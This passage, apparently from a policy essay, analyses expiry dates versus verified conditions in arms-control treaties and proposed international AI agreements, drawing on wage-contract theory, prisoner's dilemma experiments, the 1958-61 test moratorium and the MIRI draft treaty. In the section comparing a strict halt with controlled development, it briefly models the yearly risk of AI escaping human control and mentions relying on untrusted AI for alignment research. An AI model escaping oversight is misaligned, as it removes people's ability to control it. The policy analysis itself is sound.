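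A certifier can also fail to approve a technology that has become safe. If the panel meets every three years and recognises a safe technology only half the time, its mistakes add three years to the average wait. If one government can block the certificate, as any permanent member of the Security Council could over Iraq, the wait may never end. A backstop date limits this delay, but it also ends the restriction when the certifier has good reason to withhold the certificate.

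The model can be extended to cover this. Suppose there is a chance c that the certifier would never issue a certificate, however safe the technology became, and that otherwise it works perfectly. Year B arrives with no certificate. Either the risk remains, or it has gone and the certifier is stuck. Keeping the restriction for another year has an expected cost of r × c × F(B), and ending it has an expected cost of g × (1 − F(B)). The best backstop is where these are equal:

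F(B) = g / (g + cr)

If the certifier is certain to get stuck, c is 100 percent and the best backstop is the best single date, which is 28 years for nine-to-one costs. If c is 50 percent, the best backstop is about 37 years, and if c is 20 percent, it is about 50 years. If the certifier never gets stuck, there should be no backstop. A backstop should come later than the date the same governments would have chosen without a certifier, because the absence of a certificate is evidence that the danger remains. Governments that want an early end have an incentive to ask for an earlier date instead.

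It can also be impossible to meet both a safety condition and a time limit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows this for a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, building more capable AI and doing safety research. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of losing human control over AI below a ceiling, and promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers the risk from every later model, but nobody knows how productive that research is.

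Gan's scenario takes its numbers from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the time limit allows 30. Without new safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the risk nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, with all computing power devoted to safety, this takes 17.2 months. If research is half as productive, it takes over 34 months, and no policy can meet both the time limit and the risk ceiling.

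The exact limit is 0.57 of the assumed productivity. Gan also finds a policy that works down to 0.69, in which the company does only safety research for a year and then follows its original development path. It is not known whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69. An agreement that promises both safety and a backstop therefore depends on a minimum rate of progress, even if its drafters don't state this.

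### A parallel in wage contracts

Economists have studied a similar choice in labour contracts. When a union and an employer fix wages for several years, prices may rise or productivity may fall in the meantime. They can guard against this by signing a short contract or by indexing the wage, which means tying it to a published measure of prices. *On Indexation and Contract Length* (Gray 1978) analyses both options together, and Koremenos cites it in her work on finite treaty terms.

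Knowles (2010), in *Discussion*, sets out Gray's model. Shocks to the money supply and productivity accumulate over time, so a wage agreed today is likely to be further from the right one in five years than in one. A planner chooses the contract's length and degree of indexation to keep output as close as possible to its full-employment level. Each new contract also has a fixed cost, which discourages very short ones.

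If only the money supply varies, full indexation works because it preserves the real value of wages. A fall in productivity also raises prices, but real wages should then fall, and full indexation would prevent that. A price index cannot distinguish between the two shocks. The best contract is therefore only partly indexed, and it ends after a while so that the two sides can correct the errors that indexation left.

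Larger shocks of either kind and a poorly chosen degree of indexation both shorten the best contract. In Knowles's formula, the best length grows without limit as either kind of shock disappears, because indexation can then fully correct for the other kind.

In an arms-control treaty, the verified condition corresponds to the index, and the expiry date corresponds to the length of the contract. If the parties can measure the risk well, they hardly need an expiry date. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about climate agreements. If countries can verify a change in circumstances, they can make the agreement permanent, with limits that adjust to the change. If they can all see the change but cannot verify it well enough to write it into the agreement, a finite term lets them update the limits, and greater uncertainty calls for a shorter term.

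Some evidence suggests that real negotiators behave as Gray predicted. In *Uncertainty and Labor Contract Durations*, Rich and Tracy (2000) examined American union contracts covering at least 1,000 workers from 1970 to 1995. Contracts were shorter when monetary or real economic uncertainty was greater. (Knowles, discussing a study of Canadian contracts, reports this effect only for monetary uncertainty.) But 63 percent of the American contracts had neither a cost-of-living clause nor a scheduled date for reopening wages. Of those the parties replaced on time, 93 percent had lasted a whole number of years. Even people bargaining over their own pay often choose a round date without either provision for adjustment.

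Wage contracts and arms-control treaties differ in what happens when they expire. When a wage contract ends, the employer still needs workers, and the two sides normally sign another. In the United States, as Rich and Tracy point out, the old terms of employment remain in force until the parties agree on new ones or reach an impasse. New START's limits had no such protection, so Gray's advice to shorten the term when the index is poor does not apply to a treaty whose restrictions lapse at the end. It would apply better if the old limits stayed in force during renegotiation, which Harstad recommends over letting commitments expire.

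### What the simple model leaves out

The year in which a technology becomes manageable depends on what people do while the restriction lasts, but the model treats that year, X, as fixed but unknown. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge that takes 17 months to produce with all of the company's computing power would take about 47 months with the usual 5 percent, and about 94 months if the company did no dedicated safety research and learned only from running its existing models. A ten-year restriction with a serious research programme is therefore a very different policy from a ten-year restriction without one.

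When a rule fixes the timetable, the risk depends on how well safety research succeeds, whereas under a risk ceiling the length of the delay does. Gan's ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development alone can do harm. In the scenario, fixed minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research delay development by a year. They would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would operate each dangerous model for longer.

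Technology outside the limits also keeps advancing. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, whatever the rules on its use. A company that starts a year late can follow the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it still uses half, it will move faster than it would have without the pause. An agreement that restricted the training of AI models but not the production of chips could therefore end with a sudden rush of AI development.

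The rush after a pause could either lower or raise the risk. Gan finds that an early 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learned anything from it, because the company would afterwards pass more quickly through the stages at which its models are most dangerous. But this assumes that rushing doesn't make each advance riskier. If faster progress leads to more mistakes, the pause could do more harm than good.

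The standard for "manageable" can also change. Suppose safety researchers have to close a gap of 10 units and gain 1 unit a year, so they finish in 10 years. If advances elsewhere raise the requirement by half a unit a year, they need 20 years, and if it rises by a full unit a year, they never finish. A small change in the speed of outside progress can turn a temporary problem into a permanent one, and an expiry date fixed at the start won't adjust to that change.

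Old safety knowledge may also lose value as the technology changes, so the timing of a restriction matters as well as its length. In one version of Gan's scenario, safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves, but half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end. A 12-month pause then does the most good if it begins in the tenth month, though it is only about three percentage points better than an immediate one.

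Finally, X may be impossible to observe. Gan notes that no one has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and that inspectors would find it hard to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable. Governments may then choose a condition because it is easy to check. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers relaxing limits after a period without AI-related incidents, and rates this condition high on verifiability but only medium on accuracy. A ban that works will produce few incidents even if the technology has not become safe.

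### The case for dates

These difficulties weaken the case for conditions as well as dates. If nobody can observe X, a certificate may be little more than a guess by people under political pressure. A date is at least easy to verify, without inspectors, access to laboratories or a vote.

A calendar date is also hard to manipulate. A government can hide weapons, flatter an evaluator or withhold evidence, but none of this brings the date forward. Dates do not prevent every dispute, as the argument over the expiry of Resolution 2231 shows, though nobody in that case disputed the calendar date itself.

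Theory gives some support to simple rules that regulators cannot easily get wrong. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who does not know how a developer learns about a new technology, and finds that a fixed tax with a hard quota performs best in the worst case. When the regulator is also learning about the technology's safety, the best quota loosens as the regulator grows more optimistic and tightens as it grows less so. This supports firm limits more than it supports expiry dates, because the quota restrains development without setting a date for the restraint to end.

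Governments may also accept dates more easily than conditions, because dates provide the insurance described in Koremenos's models. Easier acceptance can outweigh a good deal of inaccuracy in the date, since a restriction that expires too early may still be better than none.

A date works best where the risk depends on physical work of known length. Suppose the median is still 10 years but sigma is only 0.1, so that X almost certainly falls between years 8 and 13. If a year of premature lapse counts nine times as much as a year of surplus restriction, the best date is just over 11 years. On average it leaves about three weeks of premature lapse and 1.4 years of surplus restriction, and a certifier could hardly improve on it enough to justify the expense. The INF Treaty's three-year deadline for destroying missiles was a date of this kind.

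Schedules for physical work can slip too, as the American schedule for destroying chemical weapons did. A missed date does less damage if it is only a deadline for the work and the duty remains in force afterwards, as it did under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

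## How a known end date changes what the parties do

A government that knows when a restriction will end can plan for that day, and its rivals know this. A probability model can show how likely an expiry date is to miss the risk, but it leaves out the date's effect on behaviour.

### Reasoning back from the last year

Governments often keep an arms-control promise because they expect the other side to keep its own in future. If one side cheats, the other will stop holding back, and both will be worse off for years. This threat does not deter cheating in the last year of an agreement that nobody will renew.

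Game theorists study the problem with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The payoffs below come from an experiment in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017). Here "restrain" means cooperating and "arm" means not cooperating. Each cell gives A's points for one year, then B's.

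| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 51, 51 | 22, 63 |
| A arms | 63, 22 | 39, 39 |

Suppose A and B sign an eight-year agreement that will certainly not be renewed. In year 8, A gets more by arming whether B restrains itself (63 points against 51) or arms (39 against 22). The same is true for B, so both arm. In year 7, both expect to arm in year 8 whatever happens, so neither can gain anything later by holding back now. Both arm in year 7 too, and the same reasoning applies to year 6 and every earlier year. They end up with 312 points each instead of the 408 they would have had from eight years of mutual restraint.

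A chance of renewal changes this. Suppose the two sides renew for another eight years with probability q each time a term ends, but never cooperate again once either has cheated. Cheating in year 8 gains 12 points. It also gives up the chance of further terms, each worth 96 points more than an arms race, so restraint pays if:

96q / (1 − q) > 12

This holds whenever q is above one in nine. If the agreement could end after any year, restraint is worthwhile as long as the chance of it lasting another year is above one half. The end-of-game argument may therefore apply poorly to treaties that governments expect to renew or replace. During New START's last year, Russia offered to keep the limits for longer.

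Uncertainty about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible with only a very small departure from *common knowledge* of the number of rounds. (Common knowledge means that all players know the number, know that the others know it, and so on without end.) But cooperation is not guaranteed, because two players who expect the worst of each other can still arm from the start.

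### What players do in the laboratory

People cooperate much more than the backward reasoning predicts. Embrey and colleagues had New York University students play for money in pairs. The students knew how many rounds each game would last and changed partners at random after every game. Each student played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with one of two sets of payoffs. The "easy" payoffs are those in the table above. In the "difficult" set, a player who defected against a cooperating partner got 87 points and the partner got 5.

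| Payoffs and length | Chance of a cooperative partner needed | Cooperation in first round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |

The second column, calculated from the payoffs, gives the chance of meeting a cooperative partner at which a player who cooperates until the partner defects does as well as one who always defects. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that this figure would be the same in the two middle rows, although one game is twice as long. First-round cooperation was also about the same in both. This suggests that longer games encourage cooperation mainly because there is more to gain, not because people find it hard to reason back through eight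 rounds.

With practice, most students settled on cooperating until a chosen round and defecting from then on, or earlier if their partner defected. If a partner is going to defect in round 5, the best reply is to defect in round 4, so the planned round of defection tends to get earlier. In the easy eight-round game, excluding pairs that failed in the first round, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier for every ten games.

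Older experiments had seemed to give conflicting results on whether experience helps or hurts cooperation. Embrey and colleagues obtained the data from five of them and found two opposing effects. As beginners gain experience, they stop switching back and forth between cooperating and defecting, which raises cooperation in early rounds, but cooperation in late rounds falls. In a simulation based on the students' behaviour, first-round cooperation in the easy eight-round game was still above 80 percent after 1,000 games, while in the other three it soon fell below 10 percent.

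Governments resemble the beginners more than the veterans, since none has gone through 30 arms-control treaties in a row. In the students' first five easy eight-round games, cooperation held up until about the sixth round. A fixed end date therefore seems more likely to undermine cooperation near the end of a treaty than throughout it. The length of the game may also matter less than whether the players know when it will end. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* cites an earlier experiment in which people cooperated more when the end was uncertain than when it was fixed, even though the expected number of rounds was the same. But the paper also finds that even experienced players often fail to cooperate when they could.

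Unlike the students, governments can prepare secretly for what comes next. They can also prepare without cheating. Iran's nuclear deal allowed it to develop better centrifuges before the main limits expired. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and began building the *Yamato* only after the limits had ended.

### Investing before a renegotiation

An approaching end date can also discourage work that would make the next agreement easier to keep. Harstad shows this for climate agreements, in a model where countries bargain over emissions but each decides for itself how much to invest in green energy. A country that has built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to cut more in the next agreement. Countries expect this, so they build fewer wind farms. Economists call this a *hold-up problem*.

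A small example, with numbers that are not Harstad's, shows how much of the benefit an investor can lose. Two countries negotiate a joint emissions limit of 120 units and divide it so that both can use the same amount of energy. If each has 10 units of green energy, each gets 60 units of emissions and uses 70 units of energy. If one of them first builds another 20 units of green energy, each can use 80 units of energy, so the investor's emissions allowance falls to 50 and the other country's rises to 70. The investor has paid for 20 units of green energy but can use only 10 more units of energy than before, and with ten countries it would have gained only two.

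In Harstad's model, investment can even fall below what countries would do with no agreement at all. A country that expects negotiations to reduce emissions has less reason to build green energy to limit the damage itself. With a constant cost k for each unit of technology, short agreements leave everyone worse off than no agreement if:

k > (1 − δq) × n / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of countries, q is now the share of the technology that survives until the next negotiation, and δ is the weight countries give the next period relative to this one. With two countries, k has to exceed 2 in the model's units if the technology is worthless by the next negotiation, but only 0.2 if δq is 0.9. Short agreements are therefore most harmful when the technology is expensive and long-lasting and many countries share the benefit.

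The result also requires that countries invest before they bargain and that the agreement leave investment out, perhaps because nobody can verify it. If an agreement fixes emissions for many periods, countries in the model invest the right amount until the last period, when they invest too little because the next negotiation is near. To offset this, Harstad proposes a tighter limit, which makes green energy more valuable to the country that builds it. He gives only anecdotal evidence that hold-up happens in real climate talks, including a 2008 newspaper report that countries seeking concessions had pointed to Denmark's head start in renewable energy.

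Keeping the old limits in force during renegotiation, as Harstad advises, also helps, because a country that can live comfortably with them is under less pressure to accept a bad deal. He notes in a University of Oslo article that trade agreements already work this way. His paper *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* finds that such renegotiation can remove the loss completely.

The argument also applies fairly well to verification. A government that gets better at detecting violations from a distance has less reason to insist on inspections, so its rival may offer fewer of them. Other countries that rely on the same treaty get much of the benefit too, and in Harstad's model such spillovers make underinvestment worse.

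The hold-up argument applies less well to safety research. Green energy makes an emissions limit cheaper to obey because it replaces coal, whereas safety research makes a dangerous technology safer without replacing it. A government that has done more of this research may have a better case for loosening the limits than for accepting tighter ones. Hold-up could still occur if the other parties demanded the results as a condition for renewal. A government that expected this might delay the research or keep it secret.

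### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty for almost three years from late 1958. The United States initially set an end date for its commitment, then postponed it, and later continued the commitment without one.

In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* of 22 August 1958, Eisenhower (1958) offered to suspend American nuclear tests for one year from the start of test-ban negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Under the agreement he hoped for, the suspension would be renewed a year at a time if an inspection system was working and other arms-control talks were making progress.

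The talks were to open on 31 October. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), all three countries hurried through a last round of tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after that date. Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing "for the time being". The Soviet tests then stopped.

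The United States later extended its one-year pause in testing by two months, to 31 December 1959. That month Vice President Richard Nixon and other senior officials met to discuss what should follow. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records that Christian Herter, the Secretary of State, wanted to set no new date. He wanted the government to treat the pause privately as continuing week to week, while saying publicly that it had no present intention of testing. Nixon worried that this might turn into an indefinite moratorium. He also thought public opinion would make it impossible for Eisenhower to order tests within about 60 days unless the Soviets did something outrageous.

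In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (29 December 1959), Eisenhower declared the United States "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but promised to announce any resumption in advance, and said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. The moratorium expired two days later, but neither side resumed testing for another 20 months, which suggests that the end date was not what had held them back.

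During those 20 months, either side could leave at any time. The N.Z. Press Association's *Bid To Halt Underground Blasts In U.S* reported that in July 1960 the Soviet delegate in Geneva threatened that his country would resume testing if the United States went ahead with planned underground research explosions.

The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, although Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had vowed for months not to be the first to do so. According to Time's *Russia*, the first explosion came 49 hours after Moscow radio broadcast the announcement. President Kennedy later counted more than 40 tests in two months. Time's *The Atom* put their total yield at over 110 megatons, which would have been about two-thirds of the yield of all Soviet tests up to then. The largest, on 30 October, was the most powerful explosion ever set off. Wellerstein's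 *An unearthly spectacle* (2021) gives its yield as 50 megatons, while *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) gives 58.

### When did the Soviet preparations begin?

Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told Time that the Soviets had been preparing their nuclear tests for much of the time that the Americans were negotiating in good faith. Most of the experts Time consulted thought such a test series needed at least a year of preparation. A year's preparation would have begun in September 1960, well after the testing moratorium's last fixed term had expired.

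Official American estimates mostly pointed to a later start. The State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an intelligence estimate written a week after testing resumed, judged that workers had been preparing the test sites "for many months" but that the decision to go ahead probably came in late July. In *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Dr. Scoville dated the logistical preparations to the spring of 1961 and the heavy build-up in the Arctic to July. He thought that Soviet design work had continued vigorously since 1958. The moratorium allowed such work, and Eisenhower had openly promised that American laboratories would do the same.

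By 10 July, Khrushchev had decided to resume testing that autumn. He told his weapons scientists that day, and rebuked Andrei Sakharov for objecting. Wellerstein recounts that the scientists then built the giant bomb in about four months, using a casing left over from a 1956 project. The bomb's size is therefore poor evidence of a long-standing plan.

According to the intelligence estimate, the Soviets decided to resume testing mainly because the armed forces wanted tests, especially for missile defence, and because Khrushchev wanted to put pressure on the West over Berlin. The estimate also suggested that they had been waiting for the United States to resume first and take the blame. None of these reasons depended on an end date. The moratorium was fragile because it let each side prepare to test and leave without notice. The United States was less ready to test, and although it began underground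 tests within about two weeks, it did not test in the atmosphere until the spring of 1962.

### What deadlines can do for an agreement

The same episode is some of the best evidence that end dates help. American underground tests in October 1958 suggested that the planned monitoring system was weaker than experts had thought, so the United States asked for joint technical talks on the new data. The Soviets resisted strongly but finally "caved in", as Herter told the December 1959 meeting, with the American end date only weeks away. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* had described 31 December as Eisenhower's deadline for a workable inspection agreement. But the talks settled little, and by the end of the month Eisenhower was accusing the Soviet experts of refusing to take the science seriously.

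Short terms also made the pause acceptable to people who disliked it. The Pentagon kept pressing for more tests, and John McCone, Seaborg's predecessor at the Atomic Energy Commission, said publicly in November 1959 that he would support a week-to-week extension but not an indefinite one, according to *U.S. A-Test Ban*. A permanent halt without inspections would probably have failed in Washington in 1958. The suspension began as a one-year offer and lasted nearly three years.

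But these short terms may have held back useful work. Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, complained at the December meeting that officials had long been ready to run safety experiments on nuclear weapons but kept finding reasons to postpone them, such as Khrushchev's visit to the United States. The experiments might release a little nuclear energy, and McCone feared that newspapers would report them as weapons tests. This was not hold-up in Harstad's sense, because nobody expected the Soviets to demand more from a country with safer bombs. The government was also planning Vela, a large programme to improve the detection of tests, so there is no sign that it neglected verification to protect its bargaining position.

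A deadline can also give weaker states leverage, as the 1995 extension conference did for the states without nuclear weapons. In Harstad's model, the threat of a short term can attract members. If a country stays out, the others sign only a short agreement so that they can bring it in at the next round. Until then, every country suffers from the hold-up problem, including the one that stayed out, so joining at the start becomes more attractive.

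### Separating the two effects

A known end date may encourage governments to prepare for a treaty's expiry, and it may also help negotiators reach agreement. If it encourages preparation, spending on restricted weapons, work at test sites and orders for parts with long delivery times should rise as the date approaches and fall after an extension. If it helps negotiators, concessions should cluster just before the date, and the resulting agreements should last. Finding one effect does not rule out the other, because a government can make concessions while its engineers prepare for the talks to fail.

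Unexpected extensions offer a better test of how an end date affects behavior than a comparison of short and long agreements, because the date changes while the rivalry stays much the same. The comparison would be misleading because governments that distrust each other tend to choose short terms, and they would probably prepare for a breakdown whatever the term. New START's last-minute extension in 2021 is a promising case if the budgets and orders from those months become public.

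Dated Soviet orders for work at the test sites would be the most useful evidence on the test moratorium. Orders from autumn 1959, timed for the American expiry date, would support the end-of-game argument, while orders from spring 1961 would point to Berlin and the demands of the Soviet armed forces.

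## How proposed AI agreements would end

No government has signed a binding agreement that limits how capable AI may become, but several groups have proposed one. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter in March 2023 and a shorter statement on superintelligence in October 2025. ControlAI, a campaign group, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024, and the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

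| Proposal | What it would restrict | For how long | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Unclear |
| *A Narrow Path* | Developing superintelligence | 20 years | Unclear |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | The ban continues |
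| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Developing the most capable AI | From the day a safety body finds the risk unacceptable | Development continues |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, and research toward superintelligence | Unlimited | The restrictions continue |

### From a pause to a prohibition

The 2023 letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. Six months was a minimum, and the letter did not say who would decide whether to resume training if the protocols were unfinished by then. No major laboratory paused, so the question did not arise.

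ControlAI asked for much longer. The first of its plan's three phases is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years while governments set up lasting institutions. The 20 years are a target for how long the measures must hold, not a sunset clause, though a government drafting a treaty could easily turn the target into one. A 20-year expiry date would suit only a government that was fairly sure the danger would be manageable by then. By the rule for the best date, it would need to be 90 percent sure if it thought a year without the treaty while the danger was still unmanageable was nine times as harmful as a year of restrictions that were no longer needed.

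The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition with no fixed duration. It would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it, but the statement names no one to verify that these conditions had been met. Pollsters could measure public support, although someone would have to decide which countries' publics count. Scientific consensus is harder to measure. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task. Repeating the survey would show whether that share was falling, but not how low it must fall to count as consensus. Researchers would also have to judge the safety of a system that nobody had yet built.

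Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, restrictions would start with a finding of unacceptable risk. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the most capable models and could halt development if it judged the risk too high. Governments might find this easier to sign because it asks little of them until then. But whoever wants a halt must make the case for it, and development continues if the institutes disagree or miss the danger.

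Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for evidence of danger before imposing a halt, because nobody can reliably predict when AI will acquire a dangerous capability and the halt may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which is more invasive. To lift the halt under a conditional treaty, the institutes would also have to show that the danger had gone, which is much the same task that the inspectors in Iraq could not complete.

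### An agreement with no end date

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Their draft agreement bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would have covered it. The draft also forbids research that leads toward superintelligence. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

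The proposed agreement would have unlimited duration and be reviewed every three years, though the record of other review conferences suggests that many of these reviews would reach no conclusion. The parties could change the technical thresholds without amending the agreement. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and the draft deliberately limits how many governments must consent to a change.

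That should be much faster than the consensus the Biological Weapons Convention depends on. But it would work only while Washington and Beijing were talking to each other. If they stopped, the thresholds would stay the same while AI methods improved.

A party could leave on twelve months' notice by citing its supreme interests, as in most arms-control treaties. Unusually, during those twelve months it would have to surrender its covered chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment to international control outside its territory, or make them permanently unusable. After it left, the other parties could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence.

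The withdrawal clause deals with a kind of breakout time. A state that left with its data centres intact could start a forbidden training run almost immediately. Scher and colleagues think that if the world's AI chips and the industry that makes them were gone, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed. A state that complied with the clause would therefore be much further from superintelligence on the day it left than on the day it gave notice.

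The United States or China seems unlikely to give up its chips when withdrawing from an agreement, especially if it is leaving because it suspects the other of cheating. No one could force either country to do so without risking war. A clause requiring this would probably work best on smaller countries that already depend on those two for chips.

### Why not five years?

The draft's case for a long halt rests on the difficulty of *alignment*, making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but they reject it because it might not be enough. Experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, so the agreement should allow for a long halt even if leaders later decide that a shorter one is enough. Leaders would probably also want years to deal with other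 problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, and nobody knows how long those would take either.

Extending a five-year halt would need the consent of every essential party, as extending New START did. But ending an unlimited halt by agreement would also need their consent, and a government whose AI industry was behind might withhold it after the danger had passed, to keep its competitors from advancing.

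Scher and colleagues also consider whether a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research itself. They think this might work with far more caution than companies show today, but would not rely on it. Early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones are more likely to be dangerous. People would also have to trust the systems doing the research, or get useful work out of ones they did not trust.

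According to the draft, the agreement may not last as long as it should. Leaders might come to fear that a secret project was about to build superintelligence, and weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. No treaty text could do much to prevent this, so how long the agreement actually lasts depends at least as much on detecting secret projects as on the words "unlimited duration".

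### The missing exit plan

Some critics share the drafters' fear of superintelligence but object that the draft has no exit plan. They favour what they call Plan A, or a controlled takeoff, in which governments would get the race under control and then keep building more capable AI for as long as they could be confident of controlling it, using the new systems to speed up safety research. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, was followed in July 2026 by a plan for a slower transition from the same writers.

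The critics mainly argue that safety research needs more than time. It also needs computing power, money, and capable models, which researchers experiment on and use as assistants. A ban on much AI research could slow the work that would justify lifting the ban, and so help prolong the halt for decades. The critics also doubt that a regime of this kind would survive for 30 years. It often broke down in wargames run by supporters of the controlled approach.

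A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose safety research takes 30 years under a strict halt but only 10 with help from more capable AI, and that either regime has a 3 percent chance of collapsing in any year. The chance that the regime lasts until the research is finished is:

Strict halt: 0.97³⁰ = 40 percent

Controlled development: 0.97¹⁰ = 74 percent

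The AI could also escape control during controlled development. If that risk is 2 percent a year, the chance of success falls to about 60 percent, which is still better than under the strict halt. The two plans have the same chance of success when the risk is about 6 percent a year. Someone who thinks that AI useful for hard alignment research would already be too dangerous to use will put the risk above 6 percent and prefer the halt.

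Defenders of the draft reply that it has as much of an exit plan as anyone can sensibly write now. Its governing body could loosen the rules once researchers produced credible *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe. Defenders think those judgements should be left to people who will know more later. A government laboratory that needed more computing power to continue its safety research could request it, and independent experts could check the need. The governing body could also end a long halt gradually to avoid a sudden rush.

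The critics answer that a body which approved new development case by case would be carrying out Plan A. This is largely true, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. MIRI also expects people to build superintelligence eventually. The two sides still disagree about the default and about how much proof the body should require. Supporters of Plan A would accept evidence that people can control a system even if its goals may be wrong, while the draft requires something closer to a solution to alignment.

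The draft lists possible conditions for lifting the restrictions: a strong field of alignment research with a years-long record of success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Requiring a years-long record would in effect set a minimum term. But the list includes no measurements, and the draft leaves the exact conditions for the Executive Council to settle later. The United States or China might block that decision.

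### Why AI strains a date

The pace of AI progress has changed more than once in a few years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examines an index that combines many tests into one score, and finds that its growth accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024. Growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, a separate measure, accelerated by 40 percent that October. In 2026, METR, the evaluation group behind the task-length measure, had access to Anthropic's internal data. That November, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

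A change in the pace of AI progress can upset any treaty timetable. If negotiators expect a dangerous capability in ten years and the pace doubles after two, the capability arrives in year six. Tighter limits scheduled for year eight would come too late. Acceleration could also leave restrictions in place longer than needed, if AI sped up safety research. A full halt would prevent much of the acceleration, so the forecast matters most for the work it would still allow.

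Better algorithms are the hardest thing to halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a fixed limit on operations would permit more capable systems every year:

| Years after the start | What a run of 10²⁴ operations is worth by the methods of year 0 | Limit needed to hold capability steady | Unmonitored H100 chips that could be allowed |
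|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²³ | 5 |
| 3 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²² | Less than 1 |
| 5 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²¹ | Less than 1 |

Within about four years, the limit on training would have to fall below 10²² operations, the level under which the draft requires no monitoring. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think that would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, and this is their main reason for banning research as well as large training runs. If the ban slowed algorithmic progress to a tenth of its usual rate, that progress would weaken a fixed limit by only a factor of nine in 20 years. A single discovery could still weaken the limit substantially. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years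 of progress.

Fixed limits have already become outdated quickly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer operations than that, often far fewer. The order's reporting threshold would have missed most of that year's Claude models, including some that had advanced the frontier.

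### A limit on capability

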